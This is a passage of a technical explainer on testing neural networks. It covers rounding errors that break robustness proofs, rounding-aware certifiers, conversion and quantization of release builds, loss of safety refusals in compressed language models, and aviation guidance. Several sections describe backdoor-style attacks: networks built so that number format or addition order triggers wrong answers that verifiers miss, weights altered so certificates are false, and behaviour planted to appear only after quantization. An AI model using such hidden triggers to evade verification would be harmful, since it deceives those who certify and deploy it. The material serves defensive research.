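A counterexample is easy to check, since anyone with the model can run it. A proof is harder to check because verifiers are complicated programs that can have bugs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), which reports the results of a yearly contest for verifiers, lists 437 results from one tool that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. The organizers' longer-term goal is to make each tool support its claim of robustness with a proof that a separate program can check.

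### Why rounding can break a proof

Most verifiers reason about exact arithmetic, but computers round. The common 32-bit number format keeps 24 binary digits, so above 16,777,216 it cannot store odd whole numbers. Consider the sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

The exact answer is 1. A computer working from left to right in 32-bit floating point gets 0, because it cannot store 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. In 64-bit floating point, it gets 1 in either order.

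A neural network does a very large number of additions, and the software and hardware determine their order. *TAO* (2025) attributes varying results in deployed systems to the order of these additions, the merging of several operations into one, and scheduling.

Manino and colleagues give an example of a theorem that is true in exact arithmetic but false for the program. The function x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use between layers, never decreases as x grows. But in 32-bit arithmetic, its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at roughly x = 15.000003. Tools that analyse the program code directly, including its rounding, could avoid this problem, and Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and an incorrect one in 3%, leaving most cases undecided. They could not reliably handle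 more than one layer at a time.

Exporting the network can also introduce errors. A verifier often reads an exported copy, and *TorchLean* (2026) warns that the copy's meaning can depend on the tool and version that produced it. The paper's remedy is a single definition of the network, used by both the verifier and the program that runs the network.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker could systematically exploit rounding errors. They took images that a complete verifier had certified as robust and adjusted the brightness until each was only just certifiable. They then searched for a nearby image that changed the network's answer, using five common implementations of the same network. They succeeded in 82 of 320 attempts, ranging from 8 of 64 for one implementation to 32 of 64 for another, which was faster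 but rounded less accurately.

Jia and Rinard reject the fix of verifying at 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because the rounding error could exceed the difference. They advise verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. A provider can already do this by recording the number format, software version and hardware with each certificate.

### The verification problem for the deployed network

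Szász and colleagues treat the exact network and the running program as two different mathematical objects. Write f(x) for the top answer's leads over its rivals in exact arithmetic, and D for the set of permitted inputs around the original. The usual verification problem is to prove that

f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in D

Now let E stand for the deployment environment, including the number format, hardware, software optimizations and order of operations. Since the order may vary from run to run, r(x, E) is the set of all results that the program could give for x. The problem for the deployed network is to prove that

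z ≥ 0 for every z in r(x, E), for every x in D that the computer can store

Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, which tracks a range instead of a single number and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. The range always contains the exact result, but Szász and colleagues prove that it can miss the result a program gets by adding the same numbers in a different order. For example, if a verifier computes 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 from left to right in 32-bit floating point, no step needs rounding, so its range is exactly 2. A program that starts with 16,777,216 and adds the 1s one at a time loses each to rounding, so it ends with 0, which is outside the range.

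If the program always uses one known order, the verifier can follow that order and be sound for that program. If the order can vary, the verifier would have to find the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Szász and colleagues show that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always find these orders, and they suspect that no efficient method exists.

The experiments used a network that recognizes handwritten digits, modified so that features of the computing environment would trigger wrong answers. The trigger was the number format in two versions and the order of additions in three. Each version got 98.11% of test images right in normal conditions and 0.11% when triggered. Ordinary settings could act as the trigger. When one version ran on a graphics processor in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, its accuracy was 0.11% for one image at a time and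 98.11% for ten at a time.

The experiment covered eight verifiers in ten configurations. All of them detected the easiest of the order-based versions, four detected the second, and none detected the hardest. None detected the version triggered by a number format different from the verifier's own.

The failure on number formats is the more worrying result. The hardest order-based version never misbehaved in any of the eight environments tested, so the verifiers' inability to detect it is so far a theoretical weakness. The format-based versions, however, misbehaved exactly as designed. The verifiers had no information about the deployment environment, so the experiment does not show that a verifier built for a known format and order would fail. Szász and colleagues do not offer such a verifier, but they expect it would need strong assumptions about the environment.

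### Whether a cautious certifier absorbs the rounding

The Lipschitz check overestimates sensitivity, which gives its certificates a margin that might be large enough to cover rounding errors. Jia and Rinard found some support for this idea. A conservative verifier certified none of the barely robust digit images that a complete verifier had wrongly certified, although a specially built network could still make the conservative verifier give a wrong result.

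Murray tested the idea on the certifier from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025). The certifier is a demanding test case because it calculates with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of its own correctness. Any false certificate must therefore come from rounding in the network, not from a bug or rounding in the certifier.

Murray first looked for any counterexample, using three 32-bit models that classify digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The search started from a test image, crossed the boundary where the model's answer changes, and narrowed in on that boundary. Murray stopped after finding 30 counterexamples per model. They prove that the slack does not always absorb the rounding, but the changes were tiny, with ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. The standard values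 for these models are between 0.141 and 0.3, at least 70,000 times larger. In 16-bit arithmetic, counterexamples appeared at a larger ε, between 0.0004 and 0.009.

Murray then tested whether rounding can break the certificate of an ordinary test image at the standard ε, which is what a user would want to know. The search allowed only images with normal 8-bit pixel values, and it found no broken certificates for the three naturally trained models.

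In the last experiment, Murray assumed an attacker who controls the model's weights, and altered each model so that its outputs in exact arithmetic stayed almost the same but rounding errors in the running program became much larger, by about a million times in the digit model. That model's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. But this time the search found false certificates at the standard ε.

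| Altered model | Certificates the search refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

These are minimum counts, because the search can miss counterexamples.

### A certifier that accounts for rounding

Using a larger L would not solve the problem. L limits how much the lead changes per unit of change in the input, so it allows almost no change between two nearly identical inputs. Rounding can shift the lead by a fixed amount however close the inputs are. Murray therefore keeps L for the exact network and adds separate limits on the rounding error. Let A be the most that rounding can alter the lead at the original input x, and B the most it can alter it at any permitted input x′. Then

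computed lead at x′ ≥ exact lead at x′ − B

exact lead at x′ ≥ exact lead at x − L × ε

exact lead at x ≥ computed lead at x − A

Putting these together gives

computed lead at x′ ≥ computed lead at x − L × ε − A − B

If the right-hand side is above zero for every rival, the program's answer cannot change. In the medicine cabinet example, the smaller lead was 1.5 and L × ε was 1.2. If A is 0.05 and B is 0.06, the right-hand side is 0.19 and the certificate is valid. If A and B are both 0.2, it is −0.1 and the certifier must not issue a certificate.

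The certifier calculates A and B by following the error through the network. Each layer can amplify the error it receives and adds its own rounding error. The certifier also checks that no number grows too large for the format. If the format is known and the software rounds in the standard way, the error limits hold for any order of addition within a layer's sums, which removes one of the difficulties that Szász and colleagues raised.

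These limits assume the worst case at every layer, so they can be much larger than the actual error. Before release, the provider can reduce them by running the same model in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how far the 32-bit results differ. The table gives the share of test inputs that Murray could certify with each method. HIGGS is a particle physics task, and the two EMNIST models recognize handwritten characters.

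| Model | ε | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included, worst case | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS, widest model | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

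The worst-case method loses 27 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but about 1 point on the 62-class EMNIST task with the same hidden layers. Murray attributes the difference to CIFAR-10 images containing more numbers, which makes their overall size much larger compared with ε. The limits on rounding error grow with that size.

The new certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches and certified nothing at the standard ε for the altered models. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a preparation step that took from a few seconds to about three minutes per model. The older method, which uses exact fractions, needed tens of hours for the same preparation on CIFAR-10.

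Murray also ran an existing tool that accounts for rounding, in a version that undercounted the rounding to give the tool an advantage. With rounding included, the tool kept 99.6% of its verified robust accuracy on MNIST, but between 1.3% and 70% on the other four image models. The new certifier, using measurements, kept at least 98.3% on four of the five models and 76.6% on CIFAR-10.

The method has been tested only on small networks of a simple type, much smaller and simpler than a dictation system that writes whole sentences. It certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, so it cannot yet help with many builds compressed by quantization. Special chips and software that merges operations may also round in ways that the theory does not cover. Murray had a computer check the mathematics, but the certifier itself is an ordinary Python program without such a proof.

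### When an exact-arithmetic certificate is enough

For a provider that trained its own model and runs it in 32 bits, rounding is a minor concern. Murray's search found no broken certificate at the standard ε, and the new certifier proved that most of the certificates hold despite rounding. On MNIST, it confirmed all but 9 of the 9,574 exact-arithmetic certificates. On CIFAR-10, it left 1,317 of 4,612 unconfirmed, so confidence in those results depends more on the search. Even so, the provider of a speech system would probably learn more from another week of testing accents than from studying rounding for a week.

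The situation is different if someone else supplies the model. Murray's alteration barely changes the network as computed in exact arithmetic, so a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish a sound model from a manipulated one. An accuracy test is little help either, because the altered digit model lost only 0.07 points. A supplier could therefore offer a model with good accuracy and thousands of certificates, some of them false for the program the buyer will run.

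This threat may be limited in practice, since Murray and Szász and colleagues demonstrated their attacks in the laboratory, and a person who controls the weights has simpler ways to cause harm. For example, they could add a hidden response to a trigger much larger than ε, which a certificate for small changes would not rule out. But a buyer who relies on a certificate because they do not trust the supplier needs it to hold for the program they will actually run. They should ask for a certificate that accounts for rounding in a named format, or run the certifier themselves if they have the weights. If no such certifier works, they can still run attack searches on the build they will use, although a search cannot prove robustness. The buyer must also receive the same file that the supplier certified, because the proof does not cover a file altered in transit.

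### Changes and conditions outside the proof

Even a certificate that accounts for rounding applies only to the inputs the tester checked. ISO/IEC calls this local robustness and notes that the guarantee does not extend to other samples in the data set. A result of 95.5% on MNIST means that 9,550 of the test images have a proof. For a new image, 95.5% is only an estimate of the chance of obtaining a proof, subject to sampling uncertainty like any other test score. Because the check is fast, a provider could run it on each new input during use and refer any input without a certificate to a person.

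Global robustness would cover every possible input. ISO/IEC considers it more practical when each input has a clear meaning, as in an aircraft collision avoidance system. An engineer can give valid ranges for distance and speed, but it is much harder to say which combinations of 784 pixel values form a handwritten digit.

The proof also covers only the kind of change specified in its definition. Suppose a digit 1 is a white line 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, on a black background. Moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black and 20 others white, a Euclidean distance of √40, or about 6.3. That is 21 times the standard ε for MNIST, although a reader would hardly notice the move. A tester can define a different property, such as ISO/IEC's example that a car must still be classified as a car when the picture is rotated by up to 5 degrees, but that property needs a separate proof.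 For the medicine cabinet, a certificate for tiny changes to a recording doesn't cover a noisy corridor, a new microphone or a nurse with a cold.

A proof cannot cover anything missing from the description of the domain. If nobody thought to include nurses speaking through surgical masks, there is no property about masked speech to prove, and the certifier will not report the omission. Someone has to record nurses on the ward to find it.

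## Testing the release build after conversion and compression

A dictation model may leave training as a 16-bit file in the developer's own software and reach a clinic as a 4-bit file inside a phone app. Several tools process it in between, and each can change some of its output. The provider therefore has to test both the trained model and the release build, and compare the results.

### The steps between training and release

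The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, written for makers of aviation systems, sets out these steps. The developer first freezes the model by fixing its weights and removing the parts used only in training. A tool then converts the model for the software that will run it, often through ONNX, an open exchange format. Conversion should not change the model's outputs, but the tool can copy a weight inexactly or replace an operation with one that behaves slightly differently.

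A compiler then produces code for a particular processor and may reorder operations or change the rounding. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) explain in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* that some processors can also change the rounding because they multiply and add in one operation. Some also hold intermediate results at a higher precision than the number format requires, and round them only when the compiler moves them to memory. The same program can therefore give slightly different results after a change of compiler.

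Quantization usually changes the model most, because it discards information on purpose.

### A four-bit example

Four bits can distinguish 16 values. The quantization tool spaces 16 values evenly across the range of the weights and moves each weight to the nearest one. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write this as

Q(x) = s × round((x − z) / s) + z

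Here s is the step between neighbouring values and z is the starting point. For each weight, the file stores only the whole number in the middle, which runs from 0 to 15. In an invented example, four weights range from −0.75 to 0.75. This range is 1.5 wide and has 15 steps, so s is 0.1 and z is −0.75.

| Original weight | Stored number | Weight after quantization |
|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
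| −0.31 | 4 | −0.35 |
| 0.39 | 11 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 0.75 |

Suppose that the dictation model uses these weights to calculate the lead of the correct drug name over a similar one. For one recording, the inputs to the two middle weights are 11 and 10, and the other inputs are zero. Before quantization, the lead is

10 × 0.39 − 11 × 0.31 = 0.49

and the model writes the correct name. After quantization, the lead is

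10 × 0.35 − 11 × 0.35 = −0.35

and it writes the wrong one. Neither weight moved by more than 0.04. The answer changed because the lead was small to begin with, and a recording with a lead of 5 would have kept its answer.

One extreme weight can spoil the precision of all the others. If the range ran from −7.5 to 7.5, the step would be 1, and every weight between 0 and 1 would become 0.5. Tools limit this by dividing the weights into groups, each with its own s and z. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) used groups of 128.

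Providers accept these errors because compression makes models much smaller. A language model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

### What conversion did to image classifiers

*DeltaNN* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects of conversion, compilation and hardware. The researchers took three image classifiers, each available in four frameworks (software libraries for building and running models). One of the frameworks, TensorFlow Lite, is for phones and other small devices. They converted each classifier from every framework to every other, for a total of 36 conversions. They then ran the original and converted versions on 5,500 images and counted how often the top label differed.

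Eleven conversions crashed, 15 changed some labels and 10 changed none. In 11 of the 15, more than 35% of the labels changed, and in one case all of them did. A developer would notice a crash or a complete failure at once, so the smaller changes are more dangerous. Converting from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite, a natural way to put a model on a phone, changed between 3% and 10% of labels. One converted classifier changed "scooter" to "moped", which hardly matters, but it also changed "cottontail rabbit" to "llama" and "black grouse" to "bee".

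Conversion had changed 4% of that classifier's labels. It should have copied the weights exactly, but the converted weights differed from the originals by 0.0003 on average and 0.011 at most. When the researchers put the original weights back into the converted model, every difference in the labels disappeared. They traced the errors to one conversion tool and found that a second tool in the same chain had introduced none.

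Changing the compiler settings or the device did much less harm. The researchers tried three levels of compiler optimization, including one that permits faster and less exact arithmetic, and four devices ranging from a server to a phone-class circuit board. None of these changes altered a label, but they did affect speed. On the phone-class board, one classifier was 81% slower at the highest optimization level than at the lowest, and in a car such delays can be as bad as wrong labels.

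These results are three years old and cover three fairly small classifiers, and developers may have fixed the faulty tools since then. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the effects of conversion today, but restoring the original weights is still a good way to find a fault.

### Later results on other chips

The finding that devices make no difference does not apply to language models. In the repeated runs by Kübler and colleagues, described earlier, switching the serving software or hardware was enough to change some answers. This is probably because a language model writes one word at a time, so a tiny rounding difference that changes one word can change everything after it.

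A change of chip can be almost harmless for small networks that output a number. Valot and colleagues ran an aircraft weight estimator on an embedded processor in 32-bit arithmetic, with compiler optimizations switched off. Across 4,288 test cases, the largest difference from the trained model was 0.0000007, the same as on an ordinary server.

*AIPC* (2026) describes a tool for moving models to software from Qualcomm, whose chips are in many phones. The tool runs one unchanged script twice, first with the original software and then with Qualcomm's. This is a good design because any difference must come from the model or the software that runs it. The tool checks, among other things, whether the run finishes and whether the outputs have the expected shape and type. A build full of wrong answers could pass both checks, so comparing the answers themselves matters most.

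### Stable quality and falling refusals

After compressing a language model, a provider may first test the quality of the model's answers and run fewer safety tests if the quality has held up. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether this shortcut works.

The study covered 51 combinations of model and format. The six models came from four families and had up to about 7 billion weights. Forty combinations used GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, at up to seven levels of precision. The other 11 used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample data to reduce the effect of rounding. Each combination received 735 quality prompts, including summaries, questions and programming tasks, and 468 safety prompts. The safety prompts tested whether the model refused harmful requests, resisted attempts to talk it out of refusing,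 gave truthful answers and avoided bias.

Kadadekar compared each build with the 16-bit version of the same model or, where there was none, with the most precise version available. A build counted as a "hidden danger" if its quality was no more than 2 points below that baseline but its refusals had fallen by at least 10 points. If quality had dropped by between 2 and 5 points, the build counted as a near case. Nine builds were hidden dangers and one was a near case.

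| Model | Format | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3 bits | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |
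| Mistral 7B (near case) | GGUF, 2 bits | −2.1 | −11.4 |

BERTScore, the quality score in the table, measures how close the model's text is in meaning to a reference text. It rose by more than 8 points in the two builds that lost the most refusals. Rounding is unlikely to have improved a small model's answers that much, so the higher score may partly reflect a change in their style.

The formats differed greatly. The last column below gives the largest change in refusals, in points, as measured by a language model judge. Kadadekar rejected builds based on both the direct safety scores and the judge's labels.

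| Format | Builds | Hidden dangers and near cases | Rejected | Largest change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8 bits | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| GGUF, 6 bits | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF, 5 bits | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 6 | 2 | 3 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.4 |

A recipient can therefore infer very little from a label such as "4-bit". The 4-bit GGUF builds kept their refusals almost intact, while seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds were hidden dangers. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rounding method, because each of the three formats ran on different software. Recipients get the format and the software together, so the losses matter to them either way, but a developer trying to repair a build needs to know which of the two caused the losses.

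### How firm the refusal results are

The changes in refusals are all multiples of 1/220, so each was probably measured on 220 prompts. In the two smallest hidden dangers, refusals fell by 12.3 points, and the narrowest possible 95% interval for that fall is about 8 to 17 points. Those builds clearly refused less, but the true loss could be under the 10-point limit. The falls of more than 50 points are far too large to be sampling error.

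No human checked the labels. The first judge was a fairly small model, Gemma 3 12B. When a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers, it agreed on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten builds changed category. Both models could still make the same mistakes, for instance on answers that open with a warning and then help anyway. The counting method can also change the refusal rate a great deal. For one Mistral build, searching for typical refusal phrases and using the judge's labels gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart.

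Kadadekar also looked at whether quality and safety scores rose and fell together across the formats of each model. For all 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure, they moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. This sounds striking, but chance alone would produce most of it. If quality had no bearing on safety, each of the six models would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of seeing both directions in a given pair would be

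1 − 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.97

The 36 results are therefore consistent with quality scores being a poor guide to safety, but they do not show that the models really differ in direction. The ten builds in the table are much better evidence against the shortcut.

The study offers a quicker screen, based on the wording of a build's refusals. Builds that refused less often also tended to give longer refusals with more varied openings. The screen flagged all ten builds and put 23 of the 45 compressed builds in a low-risk group. However, Kadadekar tuned it on the same builds. It also needs each build's answers to harmful prompts, and collecting those is most of the work of a safety test, so a provider that has them might as well score them.

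Each prompt was a single request in English, and the models were small by current standards. The study does not show whether models ten or a hundred times larger lose refusals in the same way.

### Uneven losses in a second study

Agnihotri and colleagues compared a 16-bit version of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, with three compressed versions. On multiple-choice tests, general ability and ethical judgement declined by similar amounts. Differences appeared when the model wrote its own answers, which another language model judged. Each figure comes from 300 prompts.

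| Share of prompts on which the model | 16 bits | 8 bits | AWQ | Plain 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| followed precise instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| handled ordinary users' requests well | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |
| went along with deceptive requests | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| complied with unsafe requests | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |

Agnihotri and colleagues call this uneven pattern "jagged robustness". The plain 4-bit version followed precise instructions almost as well as the original but went along with deceptive requests 11 points more often, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 19 points if the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples. The 4.3-point rise in compliance with unsafe requests is much less certain, with an interval of about −2 to 10 points. In a further run on 426 unsafe requests, scored by a different judge, compliance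 rose from 35.9% to 44.1%, which is better evidence of a real loss. The original model's rate under this judge was more than twice the earlier figure, so a comparison is meaningful only if the same judge scores both versions.

AWQ looks much better here than in Kadadekar's results. The AWQ version complied with fewer unsafe requests than the original, although that difference is also within sampling error. AWQ evidently does not always weaken refusals, so a provider cannot predict the outcome for its own model from the method alone.

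A smaller model with 1.7 billion weights did far worse in the plain 4-bit format. It solved 9% of programming tasks, down from 41%, and its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 57% to 78%. But 42% of its answers to the unsafe requests were now repetitive nonsense, up from 3%, so the judge probably counted some of the nonsense as compliance. The same build's multiple-choice scores moved by at most about 5 points, so a provider that ran only multiple-choice tests could release it without noticing the damage to its writing.

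Wee and colleagues suggest that such losses occur because quantization tools usually try to keep each layer's output numbers close to the original, without giving special weight to the behaviour that safety training added. Their method pulls the compressed model towards the safety-trained version and pushes it away from the version before that training. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, rounding both the weights and the intermediate results to 4 bits. The model's score on a safety test fell from 62.6 before compression to 60.1 with their method and 57.5 with the best standard method.

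Wee and colleagues also describe safety as "decoupled" from perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. Their figures for Llama 3.1 only partly support this. Among the four most advanced standard methods, better perplexity always came with better safety. Perplexity may help a developer choose between similar methods, but it does not measure how many refusals the chosen build has lost.

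### Comparing the two versions

Before testing, the provider should freeze the build and record the exact model file, number format, software versions, compiler settings, hardware and any text that the software adds to prompts. A forgotten setting can spoil a comparison. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026), a study of object detectors, a setting left over from a speed measurement switched the test runs to less precise arithmetic. The error did no harm, since repeating the runs with the intended arithmetic changed the reported differences by less than 0.00001. Each later run set and checked the number format before starting.

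The tester then runs the same cases on both versions, including the perturbed ones, where the build's performance may drop more. The cases should also resemble users' requests. If people will ask the system to write letters, the test should include letter-writing tasks as well as multiple-choice questions.

Averages can hide changes in individual answers. In the detector study, the performance curves of a new run and a stored one differed by 0.00025 on average, within the tolerance of 0.002. But 97.4% of the individual detections matched, below the required 99%. The causes included a half-pixel offset in the stored coordinates. The study reported the failure and claimed agreement only for the curves. That is reasonable for research on average performance, but a carmaker would need to know which pedestrians were among the 2.6% of detections that did not match.

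Testers should therefore read the changed answers to see whether they cluster. The *DeltaNN* conversion that changed 4% of labels overall changed the label on every image of one breed of hound. Similarly, a build of a dictation system might nearly always get one rare drug name wrong. Testers then compare the paired interval with the non-inferiority margin to decide whether the overall loss is acceptable.

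The provider should test safety directly, alongside quality, whatever the quality scores are. This need not take much time or hardware. Kadadekar generated 48,603 answers to the safety prompts and related questions in about 35 hours of processor time, or roughly 40 minutes per build, on a laptop and one rented machine. For a dictation system, a safety test would include safeguards such as referring very noisy recordings to a typist, because quantization may have changed how confident the model is.

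Each format the provider ships is a separate build and needs its own comparison. Recipients who compress the model themselves create an untested build, so the provider should list the formats it tested. A developer can also plant behaviour that appears only after quantization, and testing of the released weights should cover this threat.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

If a build fails, the tester can undo one step at a time. Suppose that the trained dictation model gets a drug name wrong in 4.0% of café recordings and the finished phone build in 5.9%. The tester measures the versions in between and finds 4.0% after conversion, 5.8% after quantization and 5.8% after compilation. Quantization is the likely cause, so the tester next returns one group of layers at a time to 16 bits until the extra errors disappear. Steps can interact, so the tester should also repeat the full build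 without the suspected step and confirm that the error rate falls.

Checking simple causes first saves time, because a fault at an early level can explain every failure at later ones. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) compares two sets of training software in an order that also suits release builds. It starts with the arithmetic of single operations, then checks that both programs have loaded the same weights, and then that they turn the same record into exactly the same sequence of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads. It compares performance only after these checks.

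The check on tokens is easy to overlook. Chat software wraps each message in a template that marks where the user's turn begins and ends, and a model that receives the wrong template may behave as if it had lost some of its training. A provider that sees refusals fall by 68 points should compare the token sequences before attributing the drop to rounding. Kadadekar's measurements inside the models are consistent with a template fault, because the internal pattern associated with refusing stayed almost the same in every compressed build examined, including those that had largely stopped refusing. The measurements do not establish that the template was at fault, but a provider could check this quickly.

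### The two verifications in aviation

Aviation guidance separates the trained model from the implemented one more strictly than guidance in most other fields does. EASA first asks the developer to test the trained model's performance, its stability under small disturbances such as sensor noise, and its robustness in adverse conditions such as fog. The developer then describes the finished model in writing and sets tolerances for how far the implemented version may differ from it. Next, the developer repeats all three kinds of test on the implemented version. Further tests follow on the target hardware and with the real sensors attached.

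EASA also restricts what developers can change between the two rounds. They may choose a new number format during implementation if the model's behaviour stays within the tolerances. A change that goes further, such as heavy quantization, counts as a change to the model and goes back to the learning stage for verification. This is stricter than the ISO draft, which only recommends testing after a change of arithmetic. But EASA lists adversarial inputs only for the first round, which looks like a gap, since compression can change which attacks succeed.

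Valot and colleagues propose a way to avoid repeating every test. For any input, the triangle inequality gives

error of the build ≤ error of the trained model + difference between the two

If the largest permitted error is 1.0 and the trained model's largest error is 0.55, the build's output may differ from the model's by up to 0.45. The developer does a similar calculation for each performance measure and uses the smallest result as the tolerance, which was 0.008 for the aircraft weight estimator. The 32-bit builds passed easily. A standard 16-bit floating-point format also passed, with a largest difference of 0.003, but bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer significant digits, failed with a difference of 0.02. Builds with 16-bit and 14-bit integers passed, while those with 12-bit and 10-bit integers failed.

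The second check needs only the trained model's outputs, not correct answers, so a developer can run it on far more inputs than anyone could label. However, the largest difference in a sample may not be the largest that exists, and Valot and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of the limit. The method suits a network that outputs a weight in kilograms much better than one that writes text, because no single number measures how far two written answers differ.

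The international standard for this two-stage process is still a draft. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, calls it ED-324, and its American partner SAE International calls it ARP6983. In August 2025, the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026. According to Valot and colleagues, the draft and EASA's guidance both cover only systems whose failure would have less critical consequences, and only models that stop learning before use.

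EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. It published the proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.

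## Testing for the places and people that will use the system

A release build that passed the provider's tests can still fail at a recipient's site, because the people, equipment and working habits there may differ from those that produced the test data. A dictation system tested on native German speakers may be used in a hospital where half the doctors learned German as adults. An eye clinic may photograph retinas with a camera that the provider never had. If one hospital takes blood from every patient on arrival and another only from patients who look ill, a missing blood count means something different in each. Recipients also use systems in ways that nobody planned, such as applying one built for dictated letters to a conversation between a doctor and a patient.

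Training data can also contain clues that will be missing when the system is used. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. The ink helped the classifier on stored pictures, but it would be missing from patients no doctor had examined.

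### Models that tie on one test and differ on another

Any classifier trained on those pictures would probably have the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues studied a different cause of failure, which they call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data (data from the same source that the developer kept out of training) but behave differently elsewhere. The procedure does not favour the models that would work at a recipient's site. The model the provider gets can depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the model's starting weights, among other things.

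In one experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. They tested every copy on ordinary images, damaged versions of those images, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
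| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

All 50 copies did badly on pixelated images, which is an ordinary lack of robustness. The evidence of underspecification is that their scores varied much more on these images than on ordinary ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 95% of the copies fall between 75.7% and 76.1% on ordinary images, but between 15% and 24% on pixelated ones. Choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped, because the researchers found no clear correlation between the two scores.

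A larger model, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, did far better, averaging 55.5% on pixelated images and 46.2% on images with changed contrast. The standard deviations across 30 copies were still 0.8 and 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images. Both models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current classifiers, but providers still choose models largely by their scores on held-out data.

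The same thing happened with a model that detects eye disease in diabetic patients. Ten copies, which differed only in the random start of their final training stage, varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. The unfamiliar set had only 287 pictures, but the researchers calculated that a difference in spread this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence from a skin disease classifier is weaker. Its copies varied more than expected on one of four skin types, with a p-value of 0.03, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests.

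A provider can train several copies of a model and choose among them with tests that imitate recipients' conditions. A recipient's local test result applies only to the trained model that was tested. If the provider retrains with a new seed, the new model may behave differently at the recipient's site even if its headline score is the same.

### A sepsis alarm at the University of Michigan

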